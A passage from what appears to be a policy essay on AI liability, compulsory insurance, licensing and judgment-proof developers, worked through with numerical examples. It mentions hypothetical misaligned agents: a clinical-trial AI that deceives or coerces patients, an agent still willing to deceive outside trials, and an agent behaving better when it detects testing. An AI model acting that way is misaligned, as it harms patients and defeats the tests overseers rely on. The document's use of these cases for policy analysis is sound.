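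Shavell also found that a negligence rule can give a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive than strict liability. If a court would accept the £5m of work as reasonable care, doing it removes the developer's liability entirely and saves the full £4m instead of £3m. The threshold falls to £250m, so a developer with £300m would do the work under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on whether courts can tell if a developer took enough care, which is doubtful for AI agents. A careful developer would also pay nothing for the harm that remained, so it would have no financial reason to ask whether it should sell the agent.

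### Insurance, assets and licences

The table shows how much developers in different positions would save by doing the £5m of work on the same update agent. A developer does the work only if it would save them more than £5m.

| Developer's position | Saving if q = 1 | Saving if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of £1bn | £15m | £7.5m |
| Assets of £200m | £3m | £1.5m |
| Assets of £200m, £1bn of insurance priced by risk | £15m | £7.5m |
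| Assets of £200m, £1bn of insurance at a flat premium | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assets of £200m and a £400m licence that harm would forfeit | £9m | £4.5m |

Insurance makes a developer pay for the risk of harm before any harm occurs. Leaving aside its own expenses and profit, an insurer facing a possible £1bn payout would charge £20m a year if the annual chance of harm was 2%, and £5m if it was 0.5%. Alignment work that reduced the chance from 2% to 0.5% would therefore save £15m a year in premiums, even though the developer could never have paid for the harm itself. The law has to require this cover, because a developer with £200m has no financial reason to insure against the other £800m of damage, which other people would bear.

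In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell compared compulsory insurance with a rule that bars anyone whose assets are too small. The asset rule keeps out the companies with the least to lose but does not make the ones it admits any more careful. Compulsory insurance is better at both if insurers can observe how careful each company is and set its premium accordingly. If they cannot, compulsory insurance may do more harm than an asset rule. For example, a developer with £500m and no insurance would do the £5m of work, because the work would save it £7.5m. If the law made the developer buy full cover at a flat premium, the work would save it nothing, so it would stop doing the work.

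Insurers cannot learn much about rare disasters from past claims. A developer that skipped alignment work would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without an incident, compared with 95% for one that did it. An insurer therefore has to look at the agent itself. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting where it works and what its customers could lose. That should work well for estimating losses from an agent that pays thousands of similar invoices, but less well for estimating losses from a disaster that has never happened.

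Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours requiring the biggest AI developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks only. The scheme would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and ban "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The ban on captives makes sense in any case, because a developer that pays premiums to its own subsidiary has not really transferred the risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. An insurer charges only for what its client might legally owe, so premiums will be low if q is low.

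These calculations assume that precautions make an incident less likely. Some precautions limit its size instead, such as a control that stops an agent after 40 bad payments rather than 600. If 20 bad payments would bankrupt the developer, it gains nothing from the control. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that in such cases the best policy may be to exclude judgment-proof parties completely.

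A developer that needs a licence can lose future profits that victims could not have seized. The £9m in the table rests on the assumption that the owners could otherwise have kept those profits, perhaps by moving the business into a new company before the claims arrived. A developer can also lose a licence more easily than a lawsuit, since a regulator can act on suspicion. If a court would make the developer pay only half the time but the regulator would withdraw its licence nine times out of ten, the alignment work would save £6.9m and the developer would do it. A licence has little effect on a company that expects to fail anyway, because it has few future profits to protect.

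### Evidence from other industries

Two studies of environmental damage support the basic theory. Trout, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), on large-scale, long-term hazards, and Boomhower (2019), on drilling, provide strong evidence that companies behave worse when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. As with the update agent, the damage from oil wells often falls on people who never bought anything from the company.

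The evidence that liability reduces harm to customers is weaker. Trout reports that greater product liability sometimes had little or no effect on safety, and that it encouraged innovation in some circumstances and discouraged it in others. Customers can punish a dangerous product by not buying it, so the threat of a lawsuit adds less incentive to make it safe. This suggests that liability will do more to prevent an agent from harming strangers than from harming its users.

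Liability is also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites a 2002 survey of the American tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth. Having an insurer pay victims first, as the British vehicle scheme does, should avoid some of the legal costs.

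Nobody appears to have measured whether liability or licensing changes how much an AI developer spends on alignment. The nearest evidence on licensing comes from California, which suspended Cruise's permits and restricted Waymo's, but it isn't known how either company would have behaved without a permit system.

### Harms that nobody could pay for

Even £1bn of insurance would cover only 1% of a disaster that cost £100bn. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a court award would bankrupt a company, any further harm costs it nothing more.

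Weil proposes charging developers for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same underlying problem. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become seriously ill. The patients can sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the developer released a misaligned system that might have done something far worse.

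Weil's formula for the punitive damages in one patient's case is:

S = N · (C_P / C_T) · (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C_P is the patient's compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against this patient's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

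Suppose the system had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a £500bn disaster, which makes N £50m. If C_T is £10m and the patient's injury is worth £500,000, the patient's share is a twentieth of N, or £2.5m. If preventing this kind of injury would do only half as much as average to prevent the disaster, the share falls to £1.25m. A developer that reduced ordinary injuries without reducing the risk of disaster would still expect to pay the same total in punitive damages. It could lower that total only by making the disaster less likely or by eliminating compensable injuries altogether.

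N is hard to estimate. If one expert put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 and another at one in 1,000, their totals would be £50m and £500m, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Weil hopes organisations that test AI models can narrow the range. Punitive damages can also bankrupt a developer. A framework Weil was due to present at Harvard College (2026) combines them with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. English courts award such damages only in narrow circumstances, so a British regulator might apply the idea more easily, by basing the fine for a near miss partly on the harm it could have caused.

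Who receives the money can also matter. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a collision between two self-driving cars that costs each owner $25,000. Under strict liability, each manufacturer pays the other car's owner and recovers the cost from its own customers. Each owner receives $25,000 for the damage and pays $25,000 through higher charges, so each still bears only half of the $50,000 total, as it would without liability. If the manufacturers paid the state instead, each owner would bear the full $50,000, half in uncompensated damage and half in higher charges, and would have a proper reason to demand a safer car.

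The same could happen when two companies' trading agents damage each other. The argument does not apply to a pedestrian, who has no manufacturer to pass costs on to. It also leaves victims to rely on their own insurance. A regulatory fine has some of the advantage Shavell sought, because the other party does not receive it.

### Which kind of alignment pays

Answerability gives a developer a reason to reduce harm by whatever means is cheapest, and alignment is only one option. The firm behind the invoice agent added an outside check on account numbers, which was sensible for that agent but left the underlying model as easy to fool as before. Developers have more reason to improve alignment itself when they cannot list in advance everything an agent must not do, as with general assistants. Unfortunately, such assistants are also hard to license.

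Liability is likely to give developers the strongest reason to improve visible reliability. Suppose the update agent also makes 20,000 small mistakes a year, each costing the power companies £400. A £5m project that halved these mistakes would save the developer £4m in claims and perhaps bring in £3m more from renewed contracts. The developer with £200m would save only £3m by preventing a £1bn disaster, so it would choose the project that reduces small mistakes, even though the public would be better off if it prevented the disaster.

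Punitive damages are meant to correct this, but they could also encourage a developer to suppress the symptoms of misalignment. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability might lead companies to eliminate "warning shots" without doing much about catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer could train its agent never to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave it just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. If no compensable injury occurred, a court would have no case in which to award punitive damages. Weil responds by giving heavy weight to E_P, so that a developer pays most for the kinds of injury most closely connected to the larger danger.

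A licensing test can also tempt a developer to train its agent only to pass. Suppose £1m of training on published test cases would get an agent through the examination, while £5m would make it reliable in situations those cases didn't cover. If the licence depended only on the examination, the developer would spend £1m. An agent might also behave better when it could tell it was being tested. Examiners can make the test harder to game by writing new cases based on real incidents, but the developer also needs to know that it will pay for failures after its agent has passed. A licence should therefore not be a defence to a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for meeting a standard.

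### Does an operator's liability reach the developer?

If the operator alone has to pay for an agent's mistakes, the developer bears the cost only through prices and contracts. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how well this works. One developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, and only those businesses pay when the model causes trouble. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can do further safety training of their own before they compete for customers. The developer has some reason to invest because businesses will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble.

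Tsoy found that the developer may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. Suppose £5m of work would save ten bookkeeping companies £800,000 each. The total benefit is £8m, but if the developer can raise its fees by only half the saving, it earns £4m and does not do the work. The ten companies would pay £5m between them, but each negotiates its fee separately.

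In Tsoy's model, developers invest at least as much in safety when they charge a subscription as when they charge for each unit of text their AI model processes. Minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, but standards that are too strict can drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy also found that making the developer liable has similar effects to making its customers liable, presumably because fees adjust. This seriously challenges the view that moving liability to developers would solve the problem by itself. However, Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, for which the case for direct liability is strongest.

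The incentive also weakens if the operator is judgment-proof, because it can't lose more than its assets. An operator with £2m of assets would save only £30,000 a year if its developer cut the annual chance of a £1bn disaster from 2% to 0.5%. It would therefore pay at most £30,000 a year more for the safer agent, even if the contract passed the full saving on to the developer.

In practice, contracts may also shift costs away from the companies better able to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, says that developers use them to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model. However, some suppliers of generative AI, including Microsoft, have promised to cover certain claims against their customers.

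*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the economics of accidents that if several parties can each reduce a risk, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. At present, the person who approves an agent's last step may face liability while the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not. Moving all the liability to the developer would instead give operators less reason to staff their control rooms.

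The law should therefore give the authorised entity a share of liability that it cannot remove by contract. Compulsory insurance for the operator is not enough. If the operator's insurer found it as hard to recover money from the developer as German insurers do from vehicle manufacturers, victims would be compensated but the developer would still face a low q.

### Ways round the rules

A company could avoid the licence by pretending that a human is in charge. If a licence and insurance cost £600,000 a year, and three clerks who click "approve" all night cost £120,000, the company would save £480,000 a year. It could also blame the clerks if something went wrong, which would make them moral crumple zones. The regulator's inspectors could plant obviously bad payments among the requests and count how many the clerks stopped. If they stopped almost none, the company would be running an unlicensed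 agent. If inspectors caught one such company in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed £4.8m to make the pretence unprofitable.

Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its own failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting liability. They then bury the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Making it an offence to withhold safety information helps once a regulator exists. The paper also recommends that governments let companies report incidents anonymously to a shared database. That would help engineers at other firms, but a regulator could not use an anonymous report to identify which agent to suspend.

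A large company might put a risky agent into a small subsidiary. If a parent with £5bn owned the developer of the update agent through a subsidiary with £20m, preventing the disaster would save the subsidiary only £300,000 a year. Shavell's earlier work suggests extending liability to the parent, which works best if the parent can observe and control the subsidiary's precautions, as a parent that appoints the directors and supplies the engineers usually can. Compulsory insurance is a better remedy for an independent start-up, which has no parent to hold liable.

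A developer might also move abroad. Hadfield would apply the same compulsory registration checks to the most advanced AI models as to agents, so a foreign developer would still have to register to sell access to businesses in the country. This requirement gives the government considerable power over developers if the country's market is large, but less if it is small, because a developer might prefer to stop selling there. If a developer has no customers in the country but its agent breaks into a computer there, the requirement gives the government no power over the developer, and the government would need help from the developer's home country.

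### Small firms and large ones

Rules like these tend to favour large companies. If a licence application cost £2m, it would take 20% of annual revenue from a company earning £10m, but only 0.02% from one earning £10bn. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that once companies have to pay for their agents' failures, success will depend on enough capital to absorb the losses and good enough data to check the agents' work cheaply. Established companies are likely to have more of both.

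Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that liability rules that differ between American states would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replied that the proposed ten-year ban on state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's concern is reasonable, but it supports a common national rule more strongly than no rule.

Some companies ought to leave the market. The developer that earned £8m a year from the update agent, for example, was profitable only because other people bore most of the risk. With compulsory insurance, it would have to pay £5m for precautions and £5m for cover, so it would leave the market. If it earned £12m, it could pay both costs and keep £2m, but a rule that required £333m in assets would still exclude it. Compulsory insurance is therefore usually fairer to a small developer, provided an insurer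 can assess its work.

If a few large developers jointly owned the only company willing to insure catastrophic AI risks, they might overcharge newcomers or ask them for details of their technology. A regulator would need to supervise the insurer's prices and keep applicants' secrets from its owners.

Fees can reasonably depend on a company's size, because that makes it easier for small firms to apply, but the amount of insurance should depend on the damage the agent could do. A ten-person company that sells an update agent to power stations needs the full £1bn of insurance, whereas a much larger company whose agent books restaurant tables does not.
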